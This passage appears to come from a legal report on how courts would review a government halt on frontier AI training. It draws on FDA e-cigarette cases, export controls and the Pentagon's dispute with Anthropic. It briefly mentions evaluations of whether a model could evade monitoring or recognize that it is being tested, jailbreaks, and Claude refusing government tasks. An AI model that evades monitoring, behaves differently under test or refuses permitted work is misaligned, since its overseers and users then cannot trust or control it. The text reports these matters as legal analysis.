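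Before the deadline, FDA told companies that it did not require any specific type of study. It also described as critical the marketing plans in which companies set out how they would keep their products away from minors. In July 2021, after companies had filed their applications, FDA wrote in an internal memo that an application had a "fatal flaw" if it lacked either a randomized trial or a study that followed the same users over time. FDA allowed other strong evidence in a second memo in August, but withdrew that memo eight days later.

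FDA then refused two companies' applications to sell sweet-flavored products. The companies had not shown that these products helped smokers more than tobacco-flavored ones did, and their own literature review had concluded that there was not enough evidence to tell. FDA did not read the companies' marketing plans, "for the sake of efficiency". The full Fifth Circuit ruled that FDA had unlawfully changed its requirements.

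The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). Justice Alito, writing for the Court, first asked whether the FDA had changed its position.

- **Type of study.** FDA had never promised to accept weak evidence, and it had warned companies that literature reviews were less robust.
- **Comparison with tobacco flavors.** FDA had not asked for this comparison in so many words, but it was a "natural consequence" of the guidance, which had stressed comparisons between products and the appeal of sweet flavors to the young.
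- **Type of device.** FDA had earlier concentrated on cartridge-based products. If refusing refillable ones was a change, FDA had a good reason, because young users had moved to other devices to get the flavors they liked.

The companies also claimed that FDA had secretly applied the "fatal flaw" memo. The Court presumed that officials had acted properly, and would have questioned their account only if the companies had made a strong showing of bad faith.

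FDA no longer disputed that it had been wrong to ignore the marketing plans, but argued that the mistake was harmless because it had since refused other companies after reading similar plans. The Fifth Circuit had held that an error is harmless only if the law would have forced the agency to reach the same result. The Supreme Court found this test too strict, because sending a case back is pointless when an error clearly "had no bearing" on the procedure or the decision. It also doubted FDA's looser test and returned the question to the Fifth Circuit.

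The ruling gives agencies an awkward incentive to write vague guidance, which commits them to very little. Alito described FDA as "feeling its way toward a final stance". Justice Sotomayor, concurring, thought that description unfair and saw reasonable flexibility. A developer would have a better claim than the e-cigarette companies had if it had been told in writing that three clear evaluations would be enough. It could still struggle to show serious reliance, because the Court contrasted FDA's first round of refusals with a case in which an industry had relied on a policy for decades. The Court also assumed, without deciding, that the rules on changing position apply to non-binding guidance.

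*Wages* left open whether FDA should have adopted its comparison requirement through a public rulemaking, and two appeals courts disagreed about that in August 2026. Judge Huie (2026), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Drip More LLC v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*, held that FDA could apply the requirement case by case. Nine days later, the Fifth Circuit held in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026) that FDA could not. FDA had refused more than a million products under the requirement, and the court concluded that FDA's reviewers were not free to depart from it.

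According to Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026), the Fifth Circuit would let agencies develop standards case by case when they could not foresee a problem, lack experience with it, or face a problem too specialized for a general rule. An agency making its first decisions about frontier AI could plausibly claim all three. That claim would be weaker if the agency turned "no inconclusive evaluations" into a fixed checklist for every developer. The Fifth Circuit also objected to making such a standard without a formal hearing, so a developer that trains its models in Texas might prefer to sue in that circuit.

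The companies that won *NicQuid* still cannot sell their products. Continuum of Risk's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* (2026), a post by the companies' law firm, explains that the applications go back to FDA.

### Refusing because the agency does not know

When evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model's safeguards will fail. The developer may train the model if the law makes the agency show that failure is more likely than not, but not if the law makes the developer show with 95 percent confidence that the safeguards will work. The same is true for any estimate between 5 and 50 percent. Few statutes give such figures, but their wording can have a similar effect.

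| Wording of the halt law | Likely effect of two inconclusive evaluations | Comparable law or case |
|---|---|---|
| No training until the agency finds adequate safeguards | The halt stays | The 1938 drug law, under which FDA must refuse a drug if it has "insufficient information" about safety |
| The agency may halt training that "will endanger" the public | The agency can probably keep the halt if other evidence suggests a danger | *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (D.C. Cir. 1976), which let EPA restrict leaded gasoline on uncertain evidence |
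| The agency may halt training only if it finds a significant risk | Training resumes | The *Benzene* case (1980), in which the Supreme Court rejected a stricter workplace limit because the regulator had not shown a significant risk |

The law in the worked example has the first wording, so uncertainty favors the agency in variant A. The developer could reply that the law never expressly requires applicants to prove anything, and that the agency should have to justify an order that keeps a business closed. A judge would decide that question independently, but the agency has the better argument. The halt lasts until the agency makes a finding, and it cannot make one from evidence that points neither way.

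The burden of proof does not excuse the agency from explaining its decision. In *State Farm*, the Court wrote that an agency cannot justify a decision merely by reciting "substantial uncertainty". In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Court held that EPA could not decline to act just by pointing to unknowns about climate change, and that EPA would have had to say the uncertainty was too great for a reasoned judgment.

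The AI agency would therefore have to connect the missing knowledge to a particular danger. Under *Prometheus*, it would not normally have to run the missing tests itself. But a refusal to lift the halt would look less reasonable if only the government could run the tests, for example because they used classified information about weapons, and it had not tried to.

### Two ways to write a refusal

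In variant A the agency gives only one reason. Its letter might read:

> The agency denies the application of 1 June. Two of the five safety evaluations were inconclusive. Given the substantial uncertainty about frontier AI, the agency cannot find that adequate safeguards exist.

A lenient court might accept this, because the law requires a finding and the agency says it cannot make one. But the letter would probably fail unless a staff analysis filled the gaps. In *Wages*, FDA had attached a long technical review to each refusal, explaining why the missing evidence mattered. The following version would probably survive if the record supported it:

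> The agency denies the application of 1 June. The law bars training until the agency finds adequate safeguards, so missing evidence weighs against resuming. The two inconclusive evaluations tested whether the model would help a user make a biological weapon and whether it could evade monitoring. Results varied too widely between runs to support a conclusion, and the three clear evaluations measured neither risk. The agency rejects the developer's proposal to train in stages and test at each stage, because the developer has not shown that its tests would detect these abilities before the model could use them. In March the agency wrote that three clear evaluations would be enough. It has changed its view because another model passed three evaluations in July and then failed a fourth. The agency has considered what the developer spent relying on the March guidance, but gives more weight to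 the risk of mass deaths. It will reconsider if repeated runs give consistent results.

The sentences about what the two evaluations tested matter most. They explain why two unclear results outweigh three clear ones, which a judge would have to guess from the short letter. The passage on staged training considers an alternative, which NHTSA failed to do with airbags. The sentences about March show that the agency knows it has changed position, has a reason, and has considered reliance on the old position. The law does not strictly require the last sentence, but including it makes the standard look possible to meet.

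The agency can explain all of this in one paragraph. A developer that persuades a court to set aside the short letter may therefore receive the longer one within weeks, unless the agency's own staff believe that the evidence favors the developer.

### Two ways to lift the halt

In variant B, the public-interest group looks for the same weaknesses in a decision to let training resume. The table compares sentences from two possible decisions.

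| Issue | Would probably fail | Would probably survive |
|---|---|---|
| The inconclusive evaluations | "No evaluation revealed a danger." | "Both inconclusive evaluations tested abilities that require internet access. The developer will train and test the model on an isolated network." |
| An objection from outside scientists | "The agency has considered all comments." | "Two scientists warned that the model may have recognized the tests. The agency repeated them in disguised form and got the same results." |
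| Waiting for more evidence | No mention | "The agency considered waiting three months for further tests, but its staff expect them to add little." |
| A condition that might fail | "If any condition lapses, the permission continues." | "The permission ends if the network is no longer isolated, because the agency's finding depends on it." |
| The reason for a new view | "Training must resume so that the United States stays ahead of China." | "In April the agency treated any inconclusive evaluation as disqualifying. It now asks whether other safeguards cover the same risk, because that measures safety more directly." |

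The sentence about a lapsed condition resembles EPA's clause in *Ohio*, which kept the plan going without explaining why the plan would still work. The sentence about China relies on competition, which Congress probably did not intend the agency to consider, because the halt law's only test is whether the safeguards are adequate. The agency could cite *Michigan v. EPA*, where the Court read "appropriate" to include cost, but "adequate" here describes the safeguards, not the benefits of training.

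The option of waiting for more evidence deserves particular attention because, in *State Farm*, the Supreme Court suggested that an agency citing uncertainty should generally explain why it is dropping a protection before looking further. *Prometheus* would help an agency that had already looked for evidence and found little.

The burden of proof makes refusing permission easier to justify than lifting the halt. An agency can refuse by explaining that it does not know whether the safeguards are adequate, but the law requires it to find that they are adequate before it lifts the halt. Once the agency has made that finding and explained it, a court will probably defer. In 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld FDA's conclusion that shortages of two weight-loss drugs had ended, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment For FDA In GLP-1 Drug Shortage Delisting* (2026). The end of a shortage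 is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so an AI agency would need to explain more.

### Relying on the developer's own evidence

Much of the evidence in either variant would come from the developer, which has the model and employs the people who know it best. Relying on that evidence would not by itself make the agency's decision arbitrary. The FDA relies on studies that applicants submit, and a law that makes the developer prove safety would tend to lead to the same arrangement. Since 2023, federal law has let a company that proposes a project write the environmental report on it, but the agency must evaluate the report independently and take responsibility for it. A court reviewing a decision on a halt would probably look for a similar independent evaluation, even if the halt law did not mention one.

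*Drip More* shows how an agency and a court can test a company's evidence. The e-cigarette company submitted records of about 650 online purchases, none by anyone under the legal age. As Huie observed, a company's records are unlikely to include illegal sales to customers it knows to be underage, and teenagers often get e-cigarettes from friends. An AI developer's log that shows no misuse has a similar weakness because it includes only misuse the developer detected. In *Wages*, about 83 percent of respondents to one company's survey said e-cigarettes had helped them quit smoking, but FDA discounted the survey because it was not tied to the company's own flavors. An agency could discount safety tests on a smaller model for the same reason.

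The company in *Drip More* also argued that FDA should have considered approving its products and monitoring them afterwards. The court rejected that alternative because the products had never met the standard for approval. A court could likewise reject a developer's offer to accept close monitoring in place of the two missing results, unless the monitoring is itself one of the "adequate safeguards".

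In variant B, the public-interest group would ask whether the agency had repeated any of the developer's tests, seen the raw results, or learned of tests that the developer chose not to submit. The group could use Eric Johnson's questions about scientists with a stake in the result. But it would need to point to a specific gap in the record, because courts presume that officials act properly and seldom infer bias from the source of the evidence. The group would have a strong case if the record contained a memo in which staff doubted the developer's figures, and the agency had adopted those figures without answering the memo.

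## When a halt rests on national-security powers

The duty to give good reasons comes mainly from the APA, and Congress has exempted some national-security powers from that law, so a government that stops an AI model under one of those powers may not have to give the usual justification. Even where the APA applies, judges give extra weight to the executive's view of a security risk, and they sometimes read evidence that the developer never sees. Invoking national security does not by itself prevent judicial review, so the developer's protection depends mostly on which statute the government uses.

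In 2026, the federal government used these powers against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in two disputes. In the first, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two models out of use. In the second, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and two courts reached opposite conclusions on nearly the same facts.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department required an export license before any foreign national, inside the United States or abroad, could use Fable 5 or a second model, Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality. Commerce later eased the order for named partners and lifted it on 30 June.

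Anthropic said the government was concerned that people had found ways to "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The order applied only to finished models, so Anthropic could keep training new ones, but most of its customers could not use its newest product for 18 days.

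Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The department can send one without first publishing a rule. It has regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers. According to Just Security, the method is familiar but the breadth of this order is unprecedented, because it covered foreign nationals everywhere.

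Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. One is a regulation on exports that could help military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It fits the order badly because Commerce restricted nationals of every country and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would have.

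The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A frontier model fits that description fairly well. But the Act gives Commerce power over exports, so the order was lawful only if letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Sending a model's weights abroad would clearly be an export. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the model's design can run it. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country.

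An ordinary user of Fable 5 sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, design or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model. The Commerce Department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and using a model online is similar.

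Commerce's best response is to point to distillation, in which a company sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities this way. If a competitor can copy much of a model by collecting enough answers, then access to the model gives away some of the technology.

The essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover object code. This is a good argument against the order as Commerce wrote it, which applied equally to a person asking one question and a company asking millions. A rule against large-scale querying by foreign laboratories would be easier to defend.

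The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a model's individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item, such as a missile part. Commerce's letter did not take this approach. It named the two models but no answers or items of that kind.

Commerce might have been better off putting advanced models on its published list of controlled items. The Biden administration created an entry for model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule that contained it. Even with such an entry, the government would have had to show that users received the weights.

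### What a court could have reviewed

The Export Control Reform Act exempts functions exercised under it from almost all of the APA. Under section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, those functions "shall not be subject to" sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of title 5. These sections contain the rules on public comment and stated reasons, the remedy for unreasonable delay, and arbitrary-and-capricious review. The main exception is that Commerce must offer a company a formal hearing before imposing a civil penalty.

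Anthropic therefore could not have sued Commerce for explaining itself badly or ignoring a narrower alternative. If Commerce had kept the order for a year, Anthropic could not have used the APA to demand an answer to a request to lift the order.

Courts can hear constitutional claims even when a statute rules out review under the APA. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the director of the CIA had dismissed an employee after learning that he was gay. The Supreme Court held that the employee could not challenge the dismissal under the APA, because the CIA's statute left such decisions to the director. But it allowed his constitutional claims to continue, because Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep such claims out of court. The Export Control Reform Act excludes the APA but does not mention constitutional claims.

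A company can also claim that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers, which lawyers call an *ultra vires* claim. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), Commerce had restricted a Chinese textile company over alleged forced labor, and the company argued that the Act did not allow export restrictions for human-rights reasons. The D.C. Circuit required the company to show that Commerce had plainly violated a clear and specific command, and it failed to do so.

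The Supreme Court has since described such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Even a company with a strong case can lose one. Anthropic won most of its claims against the Pentagon in California but lost its claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

*Loper Bright* requires judges to find the best reading of a statute, but it relies on section 706 of the APA, which the export-control law excludes. That law defines an export to include releasing technology to a foreign person in the United States, but it does not define "release". In the dispute over access, a judge could therefore think that Anthropic had the better reading of that word and still rule for Commerce, because Commerce's reading was not plainly wrong.

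A developer could get a fuller ruling by disobeying the order. In a criminal case, the government would have to prove that the developer exported something without a required license, so a judge would have to decide what counts as an export. But a willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, and few executives would take that risk to restore a product a few weeks earlier.

### Legion LegalTech's suit

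A customer, Legion LegalTech, was the first to sue, challenging the order on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington (case 1:26-cv-02225). It disputed that access to a model is a release of technology, and argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", a category that includes books and films.

A weakness of that second argument is that Congress protected informational materials in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the emergency statute behind the 2025 tariffs, but Commerce relied on a different law. The export rules have a similar exception for published software, but a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access may not have published it.

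The government could also have argued against Legion that any harm to American users came from Anthropic's choice, because Anthropic, not Commerce, switched the models off for them. But courts let plaintiffs sue over other companies' predictable reactions to government action, and Anthropic's reaction was easy to predict.

No court appears to have ruled on these arguments. Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which would ordinarily have made a request to restore access moot. Anthropic appears not to have sued over the June order, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts.

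Anthropic's best claim would probably have been retaliation. Just Security notes speculation that the government had singled out the company because of its dispute with the Pentagon. A retaliation claim rests on the First Amendment, so the APA's exclusion would not have blocked it. But Anthropic would have needed evidence that officials issued the order because of its speech and would not have done so otherwise. A reported jailbreak gave Commerce a plausible separate reason for the order.

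### The Pentagon's two designations

The earlier dispute began with a contract that let the Pentagon use Anthropic's Claude for most purposes, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began pressing Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026, and Anthropic refused the day before.

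On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under each of two statutes. The term means roughly a danger that someone will tamper with technology the government buys.

The two designations excluded Anthropic from certain Pentagon work but did not halt AI development, since the company could still train models and sell them to others. The cases are still the closest guide to how judges would treat a security order against a frontier developer, because both courts had to decide how far to trust the government's account of a risk inside an AI model.

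Anthropic sued in two courts because the two statutes set different rules for judicial review. It challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in a federal district court in California, mainly under the APA and the Constitution. The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit and bars them elsewhere.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
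| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military national-security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on information technology bought by federal agencies |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Interim ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Refused a stay on 8 April but sped up the case |
| Did the evidence show a covered risk? | No, because nothing suggested that Anthropic would commit sabotage | Yes, because Claude might refuse tasks the military needed |
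| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No, because no emergency justified acting first | Yes, because it got prompt notice and could then respond |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| Final ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

### Judge Lin's ruling

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California examined the Pentagon's evidence closely. The whole rationale for the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract. Michael finished it on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.

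The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government offered no contrary evidence. Its lawyers instead argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, and conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

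Judge Lin concluded that only distrust of Anthropic remained, largely because of the company's public criticism. Section 3252 targets adversaries who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" military systems. Lin read this as covering only hidden attacks, which would exclude a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She wrote that the designation would fail even if the court gave "maximum deference" to the Pentagon's predictions.

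The designation had procedural faults as well. Hegseth had to determine that less intrusive measures were unavailable, and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He asserted that none were available without discussing any. The regulations also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it instead.

Lin also found signs that the security rationale was a pretext. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have implied that the military needed it. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. An agency that called a model too dangerous to operate while the military kept using it would create a similar contradiction.

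The court cancelled the designation and granted a permanent injunction. The government had appealed the March injunction but never sought an emergency stay, and had obeyed the injunction for five months without showing any harm. Lin cited that history when she refused to delay the new injunction by even seven days. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier by ordinary means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

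The D.C. Circuit had seemed more cautious in April, when it refused to suspend the other designation. The three judges wrote that Anthropic's case raised "novel and difficult questions" but did not try to answer them. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against forcing the military to keep an unwanted AI supplier during a war. Anthropic would probably suffer some losses it could never recover, but the judges thought the military's interest was greater.

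In September the D.C. Circuit majority went further in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and the company and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether their contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed.

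Lin had considered similar incidents and given them little weight. Claude refused some requests because a health agency was using its ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The argument about the operation came from one executive's question to another contractor, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

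The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use, so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But that list, too, begins with sabotage and malicious changes, which suggests that Congress had deliberate tampering in mind. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe a different sort of threat.

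Frazier's criticism is persuasive because a supplier's open limits on what its product will do are hard to describe as manipulation, and many AI companies set such limits. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what now counts as a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, but contractors of any kind would have reason to worry about this uncertainty.

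Judge Henderson dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Three cases are weak support for this forecast, because full appeals courts rarely rehear cases.

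### What the two rulings mean for a halt

A government defending a halt would rely on the D.C. Circuit's ruling, especially its acceptance of uncertainty as a security risk. At the oral argument in May, Katsas said "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In variant A of the worked example, where two of five safety evaluations are inconclusive, the agency could say the same of the developer's model.

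A developer would answer that the government was acting as a customer in the Anthropic case. Courts have long let the government choose its suppliers, and they are reluctant to make soldiers depend on a product their commanders distrust. A halt, by contrast, stops a company from doing something on its own computers with its own money, so lifting one would not force the military to use anything.

The developer could also cite Lin's point that Claude was no riskier than its competitors. That argument is strong against an order that names one company, because the government must then explain why it left the others alone. It has little force against a general halt, because if every frontier model is a black box, a rule that stops all of them treats developers alike. Such a rule is also much harder to portray as punishment for one company's opinions.

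The interim rulings may matter as much as the final ones. Anthropic challenged two designations in separate suits filed on the same day. The one Lin blocked in March had almost no effect after that, while the one before the D.C. Circuit stayed in force throughout a case that lasted more than six months. A developer under a halt would therefore care a great deal about which court Congress had chosen to hear its challenge.

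### Notice and secret evidence

The government often has to tell a company what it has done wrong before imposing a security measure. The leading case is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (D.C. Cir. 2014). President Obama had ordered Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell its wind-farm projects in Oregon, which were close to airspace that the Navy used for training. He gave the order on national-security grounds, without showing the company the evidence.

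The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision. The D.C. Circuit still considered whether the company had received a fair process, because the bar did not clearly cover that question. It held that the company should have learned of the decision in advance, seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. The company had no right to see classified evidence, and the court did not review the president's judgment that the wind farms were dangerous.

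The D.C. Circuit applied similar rules on 18 August 2026 to Hesai Technology, which the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The Pentagon had not given Hesai an adequate chance to respond before listing it, but the court left the company on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered. The court had done the same with Iranian opposition groups that the State Department had labeled terrorist organizations. If a developer won only because it had not received proper notice, the halt could likewise continue while the agency heard its side.

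Lin's ruling shows why an early hearing can still be useful. Nobody showed Anthropic the memo, so it learned only after filing suit that it had been accused of being able to access an installed model. It could have told the Pentagon in a single letter that it had no way to do so. Officials are likely to make such mistakes whenever they assess a technology that its developer understands better than they do.

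In a real emergency, the government may act before giving notice. Officials who plan to freeze a terrorist group's money do not have to warn the group, because a warning would let it move the money. An agency imposing a halt could similarly argue that a warning would give a developer time to finish a dangerous training run or copy the model's weights elsewhere.

Urgency becomes a weaker excuse for withholding notice as time passes. Section 4713 lets an agency postpone notice for an "urgent national security interest" but requires the agency to give it as soon as practicable afterwards. A decision to keep or lift a halt usually comes months after the halt begins, when training has already stopped. In variant A, the agency had from 1 June to 1 September to show the developer its concerns, so it could hardly claim that it had no time.

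Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than urgency. Suppose the two inconclusive evaluations tested whether the model could help design a biological weapon, and the test questions are classified. The agency could tell the developer only what the evaluations were about and that the results were unclear. A judge could read the full results privately, but the developer's lawyers would be arguing about tests they had never seen, and the judge would have nobody to point out a flaw in the method.

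Courts sometimes avoid that problem by ignoring the secret evidence. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The government had filed classified evidence, but the Court based its decision on the public record alone. Justice Gorsuch, concurring, welcomed that choice and warned about the use of secret evidence in court.

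The Court could set the secret material aside because the public evidence supported a reasonable inference that China might take Americans' data through TikTok. The government did not have to prove that China had already done so. An AI agency with decent public evidence might get the same treatment. But the Court was reviewing the judgment of Congress, which had studied TikTok and named it in the statute. Courts would probably defer less to a single official's unexplained prediction.

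The developer will already know some of the evidence, since much of it concerns its own model. Its staff may also hold security clearances. The Pentagon, for example, had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. An agency could share classified test results with cleared staff, but courts generally leave that choice to the executive, so a developer cannot count on access.

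### Whether the label would protect a halt

An agency might try to protect a halt from review just by calling it a matter of national security. The table shows how much that would help under four legal bases.

| Basis for the halt | Can a court review it under the APA? | Main difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The halt law in the worked example, with security given as a reason | Yes | It must still find or deny "adequate safeguards" and explain why |
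| The Export Control Reform Act | No | The Act covers exports, and most training is not an export |
| A new halt law with its own review provision, like § 4713 | No, but a named court reviews it under that provision | Congress must pass it, and the court may still find the order unlawful |
| A presidential order with no statute behind it | Not the order itself, since the president is not an agency | Developers can sue the officials who carry it out |

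On the first basis, the national-security label would change the tone of review more than its substance. The halt law excludes nothing from the APA, so a judge would apply the usual tests. The judge would probably accept more of the agency's predictions about weapons or foreign spies, but would still decide what "training" means. In variant A, adding the words "national security" to a one-sentence refusal would not make it adequate, because the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" (Lin).

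Export controls would protect the government far better in court, but they are poorly suited to stopping training, because an American developer that trains a model in Texas with American staff exports nothing. The Act also lets the government control some help that Americans give to foreign weapons programs and military-intelligence services, but that power doesn't cover training a general-purpose model for ordinary customers.

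Commerce could still do a lot of damage to a training run. Many frontier developers employ foreign nationals, and even critics of the June order accept that giving a foreign employee the weights is probably a release of technology. Commerce could require a license for each of these employees and refuse to grant it. It could also make a finished model nearly worthless by cutting off foreign users, as it did with Fable 5. A developer that expected this might not pay for the training.

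If Commerce used its powers in this way, lawsuits would have little influence on when work resumed. A developer could not challenge a refusal to lift the order as arbitrary or sue under the APA over delay. The exclusion would also bar APA claims in variant B, where a public-interest group challenges a decision to let training resume, even if the group could show standing. Commerce lifted the June order after 18 days without having to find that anything had become safer, and nobody could have used the APA to make it explain that decision.

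## Constitutional claims against a halt

As *Webster v. Doe* showed, a statute that exempts a halt from the APA rarely bars constitutional claims. The Constitution also binds Congress, so a developer can use these claims to challenge a halt law even if it plainly authorizes what the agency did. An agency can fix a poor explanation by writing a better one, but it can't fix a First Amendment violation that way.

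A developer would mainly claim that the halt restricts speech, takes property without payment or denies the developer a fair procedure. All three claims are fairly weak in the worked example. Even if all of them succeeded, only the speech claim would be likely to end the halt, because a successful takings claim ordinarily brings money and a due-process claim usually brings a hearing.

### Training, weights, access and outputs

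A judge would first decide whether the First Amendment covers the halted activity. If it does not, the government needs only a rational basis for the halt, which it would easily have. If it does, the test depends on the reason for the restriction. A law that restricts speech because of its subject or message faces strict scrutiny, so it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny and must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

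The closest older cases concern source code. Export rules required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a license before publishing an encryption program. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that programmers use source code to exchange ideas and the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the court decided. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it told judges to consider what the code does when it runs.

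*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights, because engineers write, read and discuss algorithms, while nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. Mark and Scher favor restrictions on dangerous AI, which makes their concession about algorithms somewhat more credible. Their argument about weights is weaker, because nobody can read the raw data in a digital film either, yet a ban on sharing the film would plainly restrict speech. The government would answer that a film carries a message its makers chose, while weights are mostly a tool for producing text that nobody has chosen yet.

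If a judge treated weights as speech, a ban on publishing them could be hard to defend. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979, a federal judge did find enough danger to stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information.

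Training is further from speech than publishing is. During a halt, a developer can still publish its training code and discuss it at conferences. The halt only stops it from running the code on a very large number of chips, so *Bernstein* and *Junger* help the developer less than they first seem to.

The developer would have a better argument under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned state laws that limited how social-media platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks other people's posts under its own standards. A developer likewise chooses its training data and decides which requests the model should refuse. But the Court did not decide whether this reasoning also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Barrett, concurring, asked whether a platform that leaves moderation to an AI model has made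 an expressive choice.

Lower courts are already using that opening. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a state law on addictive feeds, treating personalized feeds for minors as a "mirror" of users' interests and not as speech (Stanciuc 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes the ruling for protecting a platform that blocks speech but not one that recommends it. Under the judge's reasoning, a developer's rules about what its model should refuse might count as expression even if most of the training run did not.

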